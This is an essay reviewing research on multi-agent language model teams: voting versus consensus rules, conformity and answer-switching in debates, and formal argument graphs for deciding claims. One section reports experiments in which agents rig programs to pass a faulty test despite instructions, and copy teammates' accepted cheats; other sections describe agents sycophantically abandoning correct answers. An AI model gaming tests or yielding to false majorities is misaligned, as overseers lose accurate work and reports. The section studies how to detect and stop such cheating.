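*Voting or Consensus?* compares two kinds of rules for choosing a team's final answer, using three agents that run on the same model and have different expert personas. Under a consensus rule, the discussion stops once enough agents accept the current answer. Under a voting rule, the agents talk for three rounds and then vote among the proposed answers. In the equal-cost tests, by contrast, the agents voted independently, without discussion.

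With Llama 3 8B, consensus was 2.8 points better on average on three tests of knowledge, and voting was 13.2 points better on three tests of reasoning. The paper recommends choosing the rule by the type of task. Kaesberg (2024), in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, reports the same experiments in more detail and adds competition mathematics. The results for the larger Llama 3 70B weaken the recommendation considerably:

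| Test | 8B: consensus | 8B: vote | 70B: consensus | 70B: vote | 70B: one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 54.0 | 51.7 | 72.7 | 73.8 | 75.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 36.0 | 31.1 | 57.2 | 54.6 | 60.8 |
| GPQA | 31.0 | 29.7 | 45.2 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 43.6 | 56.7 | 56.4 | 69.9 | 68.0 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step questions) | 58.4 | 58.6 | 79.5 | 80.5 | 78.2 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 28.4 | 54.8 | 60.9 | 59.6 | 66.8 |
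| Competition mathematics | 9.7 | 8.4 | 23.2 | 12.0 | 26.7 |

Two thirds of voting's 13.2-point lead comes from the murder mysteries, where Kaesberg warns that the small model often failed to follow the prompt under the consensus rules. The 70B model had no such trouble, and the lead vanished. Voting kept its advantage on the reading test, while consensus did much better on mathematics, which barely tests knowledge. A single agent reasoning step by step beat both voting and consensus on five of the seven tests.

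Some questions in the reading test have no answer in the passage, and the right response is to say so. Consensus rules, especially strict ones, did better than voting on these questions, while voting did better on questions that had an answer. A plausible answer invented by one agent can attract votes, but it is less likely to be accepted by every agent. A consensus rule may therefore suit tasks where a false answer does more harm than no answer.

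Discussions were also shorter under consensus, averaging 1.4 rounds compared with 3.4 under voting. On MMLU, 80 percent of discussions under the majority rule ended in the first round, in which one agent drafts an answer and the others can simply accept it. As a result, consensus took roughly five times the computing time of one step-by-step answer, while voting took 15 times. But some of the difference in accuracy may come from the length of the discussion rather than the rule.

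Agents also agree too readily for some voting rules to work. When they could approve any number of answers, they approved so many that 59 percent of MMLU discussions ended without a decision.

Keeping the agents independent helped more reliably than changing the decision rule. On StrategyQA, having every agent draft its own answer first raised accuracy by 3.3 points on average. Showing agents only the answers from the previous round, with no discussion, raised it by 7.4 points. Prompting agents to be more critical raised it by only 1.1 points, and letting them share their reasoning but not their answers lowered it by 6.4.

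### A test on legal questions

*L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar comparison on Japanese civil law, using 264 questions from three years of a competition. For each question, teams of three agents decided whether a statement followed from one or more given articles of the code. The consensus rule required all three agents to agree, but accepted a two-thirds majority at the time limit. Under the voting rule, agents ranked the answers after three rounds.

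| Model | Consensus | Vote after discussion | Vote over three samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 88.5 | 84.8 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.6 | 85.2 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.2 | 89.4 | 83.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.5 | 68.5 | 73.1 |

Consensus did better than voting with the two larger models and worse with the two smaller ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that pressure to agree leads capable agents to check each other's arguments, but leads weaker ones to adopt the first speaker's answer. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The differences are 2 to 4 points, a score on 264 questions has a margin of error of about 4 points, and a pattern across four models could easily be chance.

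Discussion scored higher than three-sample voting with two of the models and lower with the other two. The samples were nearly identical because the researchers set the models' randomness very low. For two of the models, the vote scored exactly the same as a single answer from the same kind of prompt. A vote over more varied samples might have scored higher.

In the transcripts for one question, a single agent read only an article's main clause in three separate attempts and answered wrongly each time, while the first agent in the team noticed an exception clause and answered correctly. On another question, about who pays to maintain pledged property, all three agents in the team answered correctly in the first round. In the second, one objected that the article doesn't contain the words "unless the contract provides otherwise", the other two agreed, and the team's final answer was wrong.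 Accuracy fell as discussions grew longer, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend stopping as soon as everyone agrees.

Voting also records disagreement, which helps identify less reliable answers. For models of middling ability, unanimous votes were right about 70 percent of the time and split votes 48 percent, about the same as guessing on yes-or-no questions. A lawyer could review the split cases, which made up about a quarter of the total. A consensus rule hides these cases because the agents keep talking until they agree.

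### Agreement as a target

Some protocols aim to produce agreement faster. In *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, Zargari Marandi (2026) asked three small models to forecast how 20 events would affect inflation, then measured how much the spread of their forecasts shrank between two rounds. A score of 1 means the differences disappeared. The agents scored 0.36 when they saw the previous round's messages and 0.43 when they saw messages from the current round. They scored 0.65 when a judge model ranked them and silenced the weakest.

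Agents that never saw each other's messages scored 0.33, and the two ordinary protocols did not differ significantly from that. These agents scored above zero partly because the measure counts a growing spread as zero instead of a negative number, so random changes alone give a positive average. Zargari Marandi did not measure the accuracy of the forecasts, so the result shows that silencing an agent speeds up agreement, but not that it makes the agreed forecast better.

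*Belief-Calibrated Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking for Complex NLP Tasks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter test for agreement. It estimates each agent's confidence from the probability that the model assigns to its own answer. The discussion stops early only if more than two thirds of the agents agree and those agents hold more than 80 percent of the team's total confidence. Suppose five of seven agents agree with a confidence of 0.6 each, and two dissent with 0.5 each. The majority is large enough but holds only 3.0 of the total 4.0, or 75 percent, so the discussion continues. Uncertain agents then hear from confident agents who agree with them and confident agents who disagree. Deng and colleagues report accuracy 2.2 points above the best earlier method on hard mathematics problems and 4.0 points above it on hard MMLU questions. The full system includes several changes, so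 these gains don't show how much the stopping rule adds by itself.

### Human groups with an appointed opponent

Management researchers compared agreement with organised conflict decades before language models existed. In a consensus group, members discuss a problem until everyone can accept a decision. In devil's advocacy, one member or subgroup attacks the proposed plan without having to offer an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, two subgroups build rival plans on opposing assumptions, debate them, and then agree on a final plan.

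Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy and consensus in a laboratory experiment, *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*. The first two led to better recommendations than consensus did, but members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were keener to go on working together. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of earlier experiments found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than an expert's unopposed advice, which is a different baseline from a group seeking consensus. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, summarise past research as favouring both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry over such advice.

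In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) found that groups with organised conflict produced significantly better recommendations than their members did on average, while consensus groups did not. They suggest that conflict helped these groups make better use of their members' abilities, which is close to the explanation Pappu and colleagues give for language models.

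The evidence on acceptance is less consistent. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) found the most satisfaction with dialectical inquiry in two experiments with business students and managers playing a management game, contrary to earlier studies. *Distinguishing the effects of functional and dysfunctional conflict on strategic decision making* (1996) found in two samples of top management teams that conflict had contradictory effects on decision quality, consensus and acceptance.

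These results don't transfer directly to agents. Strategy problems rarely have a single right answer, so such experiments largely rely on raters to judge decision quality. In the legal study, there was a correct answer, and the agents abandoned it because of one bad objection. Acceptance also matters less in an agent team. People who resent a decision may carry it out badly, but if a team of models only has to return an answer, it does no harm for some members to still disagree.

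## Transcript studies of what agents do when they disagree

A final score doesn't show whether any agent in a discussion was persuaded. An agent may say it agrees but keep its answer, or change its answer for reasons unrelated to what it read. Researchers can tell these cases apart by recording each agent's answer at every turn, along with what it says.

### Stated agreement and actual answers

Qian did this with 50 questions from international opinion surveys. Each agent first chose a survey option alone and wrote a paragraph explaining why. Agents then took turns replying to one another in teams of two or three. For each reply, an agent got a friendly instruction (seek common ground), a hostile one (stress-test the other position and don't agree without a substantive reason) or no instruction about tone. It also reported privately how far it agreed with the message it was answering and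 which option it now favoured. Some teams were copies of one OpenAI model, some combined three OpenAI models, and some combined models from three developers.

Tone had a large effect on what the agents said. They reported strong agreement in 71 to 96 percent of replies under friendly instructions, depending on the team, and in 10 to 19 percent under hostile ones. A separate model that judged the replies without seeing these reports mostly agreed with them. But agents switched options in only 4 to 5 percent of turns, and 92 to 97 percent of final choices matched the initial ones.

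Those last figures include agents that had chosen the same option from the start. Without any tone instruction, agents strongly agreed with 65 to 92 percent of the messages they read, so many had no reason to change their choice. The tasks also had no right answers, so we can't tell from the figures whether agents that kept their choice showed good judgement or stubbornness.

Because real disagreement was scarce, Qian ran a follow-up test, privately telling one agent in a mixed pair to argue against the main conclusion of the message it was answering. The other agent then switched options in 7.7 percent of cases, compared with 6.4 percent in debates without that instruction. The opposition did weaken one model's support for its reasons. On a seven-point scale, Qwen3.8-27B rated its own earlier statement 6.76 after neutral filler text and 5.54 after the opposing argument. Ratings from Inkling,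 the other model measured this way, barely changed.

When agents fully accepted an objection, they changed their answers every time in the OpenAI-only teams and 55 percent of the time in the mixed teams, though there were only 16 to 20 such turns for each kind of team. In one case, the agent accepted a point about how people ordinarily read the survey question, which it hadn't considered. Qian suggests that agents rarely raise points the others have missed when they all work from the same prompt, and recommends giving them different information or tools.

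### Escaping a wrong majority

Logic puzzles have known solutions, so researchers can check whether agents improve their answers when they change them. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) used puzzles in which each character is a knight who always tells the truth, a knave who always lies, or a spy who may do either. Three agents assigned a role to every character, then discussed the characters one by one and revised their answers as they went. The experimenters varied the team's size and mix of models, whether agents saw each other's confidence, the order of discussion, the number of passes and the difficulty of the puzzles.

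The share of puzzles that teams solved completely rose from 17 to 69 percent with four characters and from 3 to 36 percent with eight. There was no control in which agents went through the characters again by themselves, so working in small steps might explain a good deal of the improvement. A supervisor model also broke ties, but that can't explain all of the improvement, because individual agents also rose from 35 to 77 percent on the four-character puzzles.

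The strongest predictor of a team's final accuracy was its accuracy before the discussion. Teams also did better, other things equal, when their first answers had no clear majority. Making confidence visible, changing the order of discussion and adding a second pass made no significant difference. Larger teams scored higher, but the fourth agent that Wu and colleagues added was the strongest model, so size itself may not be the cause.

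Agents in a correct majority ended up right more than 97 percent of the time. Agents in a wrong majority usually stayed with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash left it in 34 percent of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30 percent, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 4 percent of cases in one team.

Agents were more likely to change their minds correctly when they followed sound arguments. Those that responded properly to arguments that DeepSeek-R1 rated highly were right over 90 percent of the time. Those that didn't were right less than 55 percent of the time, for all but one model. Some of this correlation is expected, because a valid argument in a logic puzzle leads to the right answer, and DeepSeek-R1 may have rated arguments highly when it agreed with their conclusions.

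### Correct answers abandoned

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* that debate often lowered accuracy on ordinary test questions. They formed all ten possible three-agent teams from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, all weak models by current standards. In 21 of 30 combinations of team and test, the team's vote after two rounds of debate was less accurate than a vote on its first answers. All ten teams got worse on common-sense questions, while six improved on grade-school maths. Many of the differences were only one or two percentage points, but the team of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40 to 28 percent on MMLU.

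Agents abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones, and they were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues told the models that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer, an idea taken from survey research, where cash rewards for accuracy reduce partisan answers. The promised payoff didn't help, and in many cases the agents gave up more right answers than they had without it.

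Some of these changes might have happened without any discussion. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions, and the experiment continued with the 1,040 questions on which they disagreed and for which full records existed. Agents changed their answers 37 percent of the time when they reconsidered alone, 47 percent when they saw the other agents' answers, and 51 percent when they saw both the answers and the reasons.

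Even so, when agents had kept an answer after reconsidering it alone, they switched to another agent's answer 29 percent of the time once they could see it. Of these 960 changes, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

After adjusting for how many others shared an agent's first answer, Hao and colleagues found that agents slightly favoured correct answers. When agents saw only answers, wrong agents adopted an available correct answer 33 percent of the time, and right agents adopted a wrong one 24 percent of the time. When agents also saw reasons, the figures were 40 and 32 percent. Reasons therefore made both right and wrong agents more likely to switch, without making them noticeably better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

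This slight lean didn't improve the team's decision. On the full set of questions, a vote scored 77.35 percent both after full debate and after the agents reconsidered alone, and the debate used 57 percent more tokens. Each method got 107 questions right that the other got wrong.

False reasons can also be persuasive. In a separate test on questions where GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, the model adopted a wrong answer 64 percent of the time when one other agent merely stated it, and 87 percent of the time when that agent gave a plausible false explanation. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a newer model, the figures were 20 and 37 percent.

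### Telling agents how to regard each other

Besides using tone instructions to change how agents reply, a designer can tell agents how they relate to each other. In Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, three agents read positive, negative or neutral statements about how they regarded, trusted or influenced one another, then held a two-round peer debate.

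The clearest effect appeared when three open-weight models disagreed about MMLU-Pro questions. They ended in unanimous agreement on 33.8 percent of these questions with negative statements about influence and on 76.9 percent with positive ones, but the share of unanimous answers that were right fell from 66.9 to 58.4 percent. Correct agreement therefore doubled, from about 23 to 45 percent of the disputed questions, while wrong agreement nearly tripled, from 11 to 32 percent.

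Agents almost never went from a correct majority to agreement on a wrong answer under either kind of statement. The extra agreement on wrong answers therefore came mainly from questions where two agents already supported the same wrong answer or all three had answered differently.

Leaving relationships out of the prompt is safer when the aim is accuracy. Shen and colleagues found that describing every relationship as positive led to lower accuracy than giving no description in 10 of 12 comparisons, and describing every relationship as neutral did so in all 12. Positive descriptions were more useful in a simulated fishery, where agents had to limit their combined catch and agreement was part of the task.

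A meaningless group label can affect how often a model adopts other agents' wrong answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models by showing them seven other agents that all gave the same wrong answer. The models adopted it in 13.3 percent of trials. When the experimenters assigned the models to a "blue" group, the rate rose to 16.4 percent if the other agents were also blue and fell to 4.2 percent if they were green.

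The experimenters also added an eighth agent that gave the right answer. In classic experiments with people, one such ally cuts conformity from about 32 to 5.5 percent. An ally from the majority's group had no effect on the models. When the majority belonged to the model's group and the ally didn't, conformity rose to an average of 21.4 percent across several kinds of group. A critic that the other agents treat as an outsider could therefore make them conform more. Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of these group effects and halved conformity to an unlabelled majority, to 6.7 percent.

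### Why some agents hold firm and others yield

The rates of change differ greatly between experiments:

| Questions | What an agent saw | How often it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Survey opinions (Qian) | Initial answers and one other agent's arguments | Switched in 4–5% of turns |
| Tests with right answers (Soffer and colleagues) | Seven identical wrong answers | Adopted the wrong answer in 13% of trials, or 7% with reasoning |
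| MMLU-Pro, disputed questions only (Hao and colleagues) | Four other agents' answers | Adopted another answer in 29% of cases where its own had survived solitary reconsideration |

Confidence probably explains much of this. The disputed questions made up about a fifth of the MMLU-Pro set. Copies of GPT-4o had already given different answers to them, which suggests that the model was unsure. The survey agents were much surer once they had answered. Before later turns, the two models whose probabilities Qian could read gave their chosen option average probabilities of 92 and 96 percent.

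Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tested directly whether models give in more often when they are less confident. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with whoever it is talking to, whatever the facts. They sampled each model's answer to a question many times, then had a user suggest a different, wrong option. On economics questions, GPT-5.4 switched 5.5 percent of the time when its samples had all agreed and 21.9 percent when they hadn't. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 7 and 77 percent. Models may defer more to users than to other agents, so these rates may not apply to teams, but uncertainty probably has a similar effect there.

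The task matters too. An agent can check a calculation that another agent shows it, whereas several answers to a common-sense question may look defensible. This would fit the results of Wynn and colleagues, in which debate always hurt performance on common-sense questions and often improved it on maths.

Agents also differ in how much they can see of each other's answers. In the survey debates, they read the initial answers and later arguments but not each other's current choices, so they had no running count to follow. When agents can see a count, it can strongly affect their answers. When Hao and colleagues constructed the answers of four other agents, GPT-4o was right 14 percent of the time if one of those answers was right, 61 percent if two were, and 89 percent if three were.

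Seeing its own earlier answer can make an agent less likely to change it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then showed it advice from a fictitious second model. Gemma changed its answer 13.1 percent of the time when it could see its first choice and 32.5 percent when the experimenters hid it. It also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted its answer, compared with advice that agreed.

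The survey agents could always see their first answers. The agents in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* could too, but they still abandoned correct ones, so being able to see its first answer isn't enough to keep an agent from giving up a correct one.

Yielding when unsure is reasonable, and simply discouraging it will prevent corrections as well as errors. Hao and colleagues predicted which agents were most likely to adopt another's answer and urged them to think independently. The agents then adopted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, and accuracy did not detectably improve.

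### How cheating spreads through a team

Agents can copy each other's conduct as well as their answers. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong result, so no correct program could pass every test. Vaid told agents not to write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made its program pass the faulty test anyway.

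Seven percent of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated when working alone. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' submissions, where an automatic check marked programs as accepted if they passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those whose record contained only honest work.

Even in the first round, when the record was still empty and offered no example of cheating, 33 percent of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence saying that programs would be accepted if they passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents that worked alone and were given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not given it.

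Rejecting a cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them (34 percent) cheated too. That is far below 94 percent, but about five times the rate for agents working alone.

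One reason may be that agents can learn how to pass the faulty test even from a rejected cheat. An accepted cheat is also a sign that the team tolerates cheating, and agents often cited acceptance in their written reasoning. The temptation to cheat was also unusually strong because honest work could never pass. Seeing six honest teammates fail was enough on its own to raise cheating from 0 to 14 percent.

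Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, and other models behaved differently. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But models from one developer may not be reliably safer. Vaid cites another experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

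Cheating also spread without any labels. In networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. On the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Within a single conversation, however, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, most of the difference disappeared (39 percent against 32).

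### What this means for mutual checking

Honest agents can limit the spread of a cheat if they warn their teammates early and in the team chat. When the cheat had no label, a chat warning cut the number of cheats from 54 to 18 out of 84. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82 percent of agents still cheated after reading a chat warning. A note in the record, above the honest agent's own code, had almost no effect on whether agents copied an accepted cheat. A second objector reduced cheating further. With one unlabelled cheater among six teammates, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

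The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar problem in a team of 100 research agents. Invalid proofs spread through a shared library that automatically stored accepted work. Vaid notes that some agents reported the cheating to the others but lacked the tools to stop it. A checker therefore needs to see work before the rest of the team does and be able to block its acceptance.

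In the reviewer experiment, the reviewer caught nearly every cheat although it ran on the same model as the workers, which suggests that the workers could recognise cheats too. Giving one agent the separate job of reviewing code may therefore work better than expecting every agent to resist what it reads in the record. Vaid also recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. Another obvious safeguard is to remove rejected cheats from the record, but these experiments did not test it.

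## Tests of formal argument graphs

In the discussions covered so far, an agent could change its answer because of how many others disagreed or how they phrased their messages. In formal argumentation, agents still write the arguments, but a program applies a fixed rule to decide which arguments to accept and what answer follows from them.

### Which arguments survive

Phan Minh Dung introduced the basic theory, called abstract argumentation, in 1995. It ignores the content of arguments and records only which ones attack which. The grounded extension is the most cautious set of arguments to accept. To find it, a program first accepts every argument that has no attackers. It then adds any argument whose attackers are all attacked by accepted arguments, and repeats this step until there are no more to add.

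Suppose agents discussing Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize come up with four arguments:

- Physics: the prize was in physics, because she studied radioactivity.
- Citation: a website quotes the prize citation, which says chemistry. This attacks Physics.
- Doubt: the website may have misquoted it. This attacks Citation.
- Archive: the Nobel Foundation publishes the same text. This attacks Doubt.

Nothing attacks Archive, so the program accepts it. Archive attacks Doubt, which is Citation's only attacker, so the program accepts Citation next. It doesn't accept Physics, because Citation attacks Physics and no accepted argument attacks Citation. The answer is chemistry, and twenty agents repeating Physics wouldn't change it. If nobody had thought of Archive, the program would have accepted Doubt and then Physics. When two arguments attack each other and nothing else attacks either, the program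 accepts neither.

### Adding strengths

In Dung's theory, a faint doubt removes an argument as completely as a refutation does. Quantitative bipolar graphs make this less absolute by adding support relations and giving each argument a base score, which is its starting strength. Freedman and colleagues use a formula called DF-QuAD, which handles chains of arguments by starting with the outermost ones and working inwards to the claim.

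The earlier claim that Curie's second prize was in chemistry starts at 0.5, with Citation (0.9) supporting it and Physics (0.3) attacking it. Two more arguments extend the example. Doubt (0.6) attacks Citation, and Archive (0.9) attacks Doubt.

1. Archive has no attackers, so it stays at 0.9.
2. Doubt falls to 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.06.
3. Citation falls slightly, to 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.06 = 0.846.
4. The claim ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.846 − 0.3) = 0.77.

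Without Archive, Citation would drop to 0.36 and the claim to 0.53. The answer would still be chemistry, but only just.

### From text to verdict, and where errors enter

In Freedman and colleagues' argumentative language models (ArgLLMs), a model writes one argument for a claim and one against it, and can then write one for and one against each of those arguments. Given a second prompt, the model scores how compelling each argument is as a percentage, and a formula turns these scores into a verdict on the claim. A person who disagrees can change a score or add an argument, and the program recalculates the verdict.

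Errors can enter at any step before the calculation. The model may fail to write the decisive argument, as in the example without Archive. Systems that extract arguments from existing text can also confuse support with attack. If a program labelled Citation as an attack on the claim, the claim's score would fall from 0.77 to 0.05. Giving an argument the wrong score does less damage. If the model gave Archive 0.1 instead of 0.9, the claim would still score 0.56.

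When DF-QuAD is applied to a tree of arguments, an error in one score changes the claim's final score by at most the size of that error, because each step multiplies the error by at most 1. But a small change can still reverse the verdict if the claim's final score is near 0.5. A model's false belief can also distort several scores in the same direction.

Errors in building the graph seem to be common. *CAF-Gen* (Bąba and Chudziak, 2026) gave two Gemini 2.5 Pro agents 402 essays in which people had already marked the arguments and their relations. One agent built a richer graph and the other reviewed it. The accepted graphs kept 99.1 percent of the original relations, but about a third of the relations in them were new. Some of these may be reasonable additions, so about a third is an upper limit on the share of false relations.

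A language model is an imperfect reviewer of argument graphs. In Bąba and Chudziak (2026), *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, a model reviewer found nearly all the planted structural defects, such as duplicate labels and circular support. But it also objected to 11 of 112 correct graphs, and its verdicts on 6.2 percent of the correct graphs varied across three reviews of the same graph. An ordinary program can check for such defects exactly, in about a millisecond, but it can't judge whether an argument deserves a score of 0.9 or 0.4.

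### Do the arguments improve on a direct answer?

Freedman and colleagues tested ArgLLMs on three sets of 500 true or false claims, about common misconceptions, multi-step questions and medicine. They used seven models on each set and an eighth, GPT-4o, on the medical claims only. Averaging their 22 published results for each method gives:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 67.3 |
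| Step-by-step answer | 68.9 |
| Model's stated confidence in the claim | 66.4 |
| One argument each way, claim starts at 0.5 | 61.1 |
| One argument each way, claim starts at the stated confidence | 66.7 |

The arguments were a poor guide by themselves and added only 0.3 points to the model's own confidence in the claim. Freedman and colleagues fairly describe the accuracy as comparable to that of step-by-step answers, but most of it came from the starting score.

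One possible reason is that scores given to arguments one at a time aren't comparable. In *ART* (Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a judge model compares each supporting argument with each attacking one. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors, then estimates each argument's strength from its wins and losses. Under this model, an argument of strength θ₁ beats one of strength θ₂ with probability θ₁ / (θ₁ + θ₂). The system averages this strength with the original score and applies the same kind of formula as before. In a medical example, a supporting and an attacking argument of equal strength cancelled out and left a true claim at 0.5, which counts as false. Comparing the two raised the support to 0.7 and lowered the attack to 0.4, so the system accepted the claim.

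This usually beat ArgLLM. With Llama 3.3 70B doing all the work, however, simply asking the model was better on every set of claims (accuracy in percent):

| Method | Medicine | Multi-step questions | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 76.0 | 81.0 | 81.6 |
| Step-by-step answer | 74.3 | 82.4 | 83.6 |
| ArgLLM | 67.7 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| ART, one level of arguments | 69.0 | 75.8 | 79.4 |
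| ART, two levels | 56.0 | 58.2 | 63.0 |

Four smaller models scored higher with ART in the study's main comparison, averaging 67.6 percent against 62.4 percent with step-by-step answers, but the 70B model judged the ART arguments. When each small model judged its own arguments, ART's average fell to 59.4 percent. Someone who can use the 70B model as a judge would get better results by asking it the question directly.

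The collapse with two levels suggests that larger graphs may also fail. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that errors can grow as they pass through the tree. ArgLLM didn't collapse in the same way with this model, so I suspect the comparisons caused the collapse. They push scores towards the extremes, which gives a wrong judgement low in the tree more influence.

### Combining several agents' arguments

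If several agents build graphs about the same claim, a program can merge the graphs instead of counting the agents' verdicts. In *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting*, Gorur, Rago and Toni (2026) merge two arguments that have similar meanings and the same relation to the same parent. The merged argument's base score is the average or the maximum of the two original base scores.

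In a worked example, the first agent gives a claim one supporting argument scored 0.8 and one attacking argument scored 0.2. The second agent gives it a supporting argument scored 0.4 and an attacking argument scored 0.7, and the attacking argument has two weak supporting arguments of its own. Evaluated separately, the claim scores 0.80 with the first agent's arguments and 0.29 with the second's. The program merges the two attacking arguments, which make the same point, into one with a base score of 0.45. It keeps both supporting arguments for the claim because they make different points. The claim then scores 0.66, compared with 0.55 from averaging the two agents' scores.

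Gorur and colleagues tested this with six small models on questions from two forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open and Metaculus. Letting agents consult news articles helped most on Metaculus, where it raised one model's accuracy from 68 to 81 percent. Merging had less consistent effects. On Good Judgment Open, Llama 3 scored 75 percent alone and Gemma 57 percent, and together they scored 76 percent. With two levels of arguments and a neutral starting score, Llama 3 scored 63 percent alone and Mixtral 56 percent, but together they scored 43 percent.

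The Metaculus results for pairs are hard to interpret. In 9 of 12 one-level pairings with Llama 3 that used average scores, the pair's accuracy equals that of Llama 3's partner alone to the percentage point, for both ways of setting the claim's starting score. Either Llama 3 changed almost nothing or the table contains an error. Adding a third agent often helped, but teams of three didn't always beat their best member. Gorur and colleagues did not compare merging with a plain vote among the agents.

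*ARGORA* handles questions with several possible answers. Three expert agents each propose an answer and comment on one another's, and a coordinating model scores the arguments. The system builds a graph for each answer and picks the strongest answer. To limit repetition, it discards arguments too similar to ones already in the graph. A judge that sees the discussion but not the scores can overturn the result if its confidence is higher than the confidence computed from the graph.

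With GPT-4o mini, ARGORA averaged 64.9 percent over seven benchmarks, compared with 61.8 percent for one step-by-step answer and 62.7 percent for a vote over three such answers. Its largest gain over the vote was on questions about common misconceptions, where it scored 88.2 percent and the vote scored 82.4 percent. The judge's override added only about 0.1 points on average.

Comparing the answer with the highest initial score to the one that wins after the calculation tests the graph more directly than overall accuracy does, because both answers come from the same discussion. When the experts disagreed, the calculation corrected more errors than it introduced on six of the seven benchmarks.

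The paper also describes a fabricated report of a ransomware attack that three Qwen3-14B experts classified as fake, while one Qwen3-14B agent and two much larger models classified it as real. The test included no genuine reports, so a system that called everything fake would also have passed.

### Predicting debates and checking facts

*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (November 2026) compared several designs on the same tasks. One group of tasks was to judge whether 2,186 statements about the outcomes of debates and discussions were true, for example that one side won an audience over or that Wikipedia editors deleted an article. The study's own method, Qnt-Arg, has an agent argue from each speaker's perspective and scores each argument separately from its relation to the argument or claim it addresses.

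| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM, two levels | 64.6 |
| Direct answer | 74.4 |
| Vote over five answers | 76.4 |
| Decision model alone | 77.0 |
| Qnt-Arg, claim starts at 0.5 | 74.8 |
| Qnt-Arg, claim starts at the language model's own score | 75.3 |
| Qnt-Arg, claim starts at the decision model's score | 78.4 |

The decision model is a separate commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Qnt-Arg improved on it by 1.4 points, or about 31 cases. Without the decision model, Qnt-Arg scored lower than a vote over five answers. The arguments helped most when the decision model was unsure. When it was at least 80 percent confident, the arguments corrected 25 errors and introduced 33.

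The calculation itself improved the result. When the researchers gave a language model the same graph, scores and starting probability and asked it to decide, it scored 75.1 percent, 3.3 points below the formula.

The study's second method, Qlt-Arg, applies Dung's theory to fact checking. It treats each retrieved passage as an argument, and if two passages contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the other. A language model then receives every passage, along with its credibility score and whether it belongs to the grounded extension. One question was whether a very hot pepper had burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. A headline described a burn, but the text of the same report attributed the tear to vomiting. Because the text had a higher credibility score (0.62 against 0.40), the graph rejected the headline, and the model changed its answer from yes to the correct answer,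 no.

With ten passages per question, the methods had these accuracies on three benchmarks (in percent):

| Method | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reads the passages | 78.2 | 78.0 | 83.0 |
| Decision model reads the passages | 76.3 | 80.0 | 86.0 |
| ArgRAG (quantitative graph of passages) | 68.7 | 62.3 | 79.5 |
| Qlt-Arg on every question | 80.3 | 77.9 | 82.0 |
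| Qlt-Arg only if the graph rejects a passage | 78.4 | 80.5 | 84.0 |

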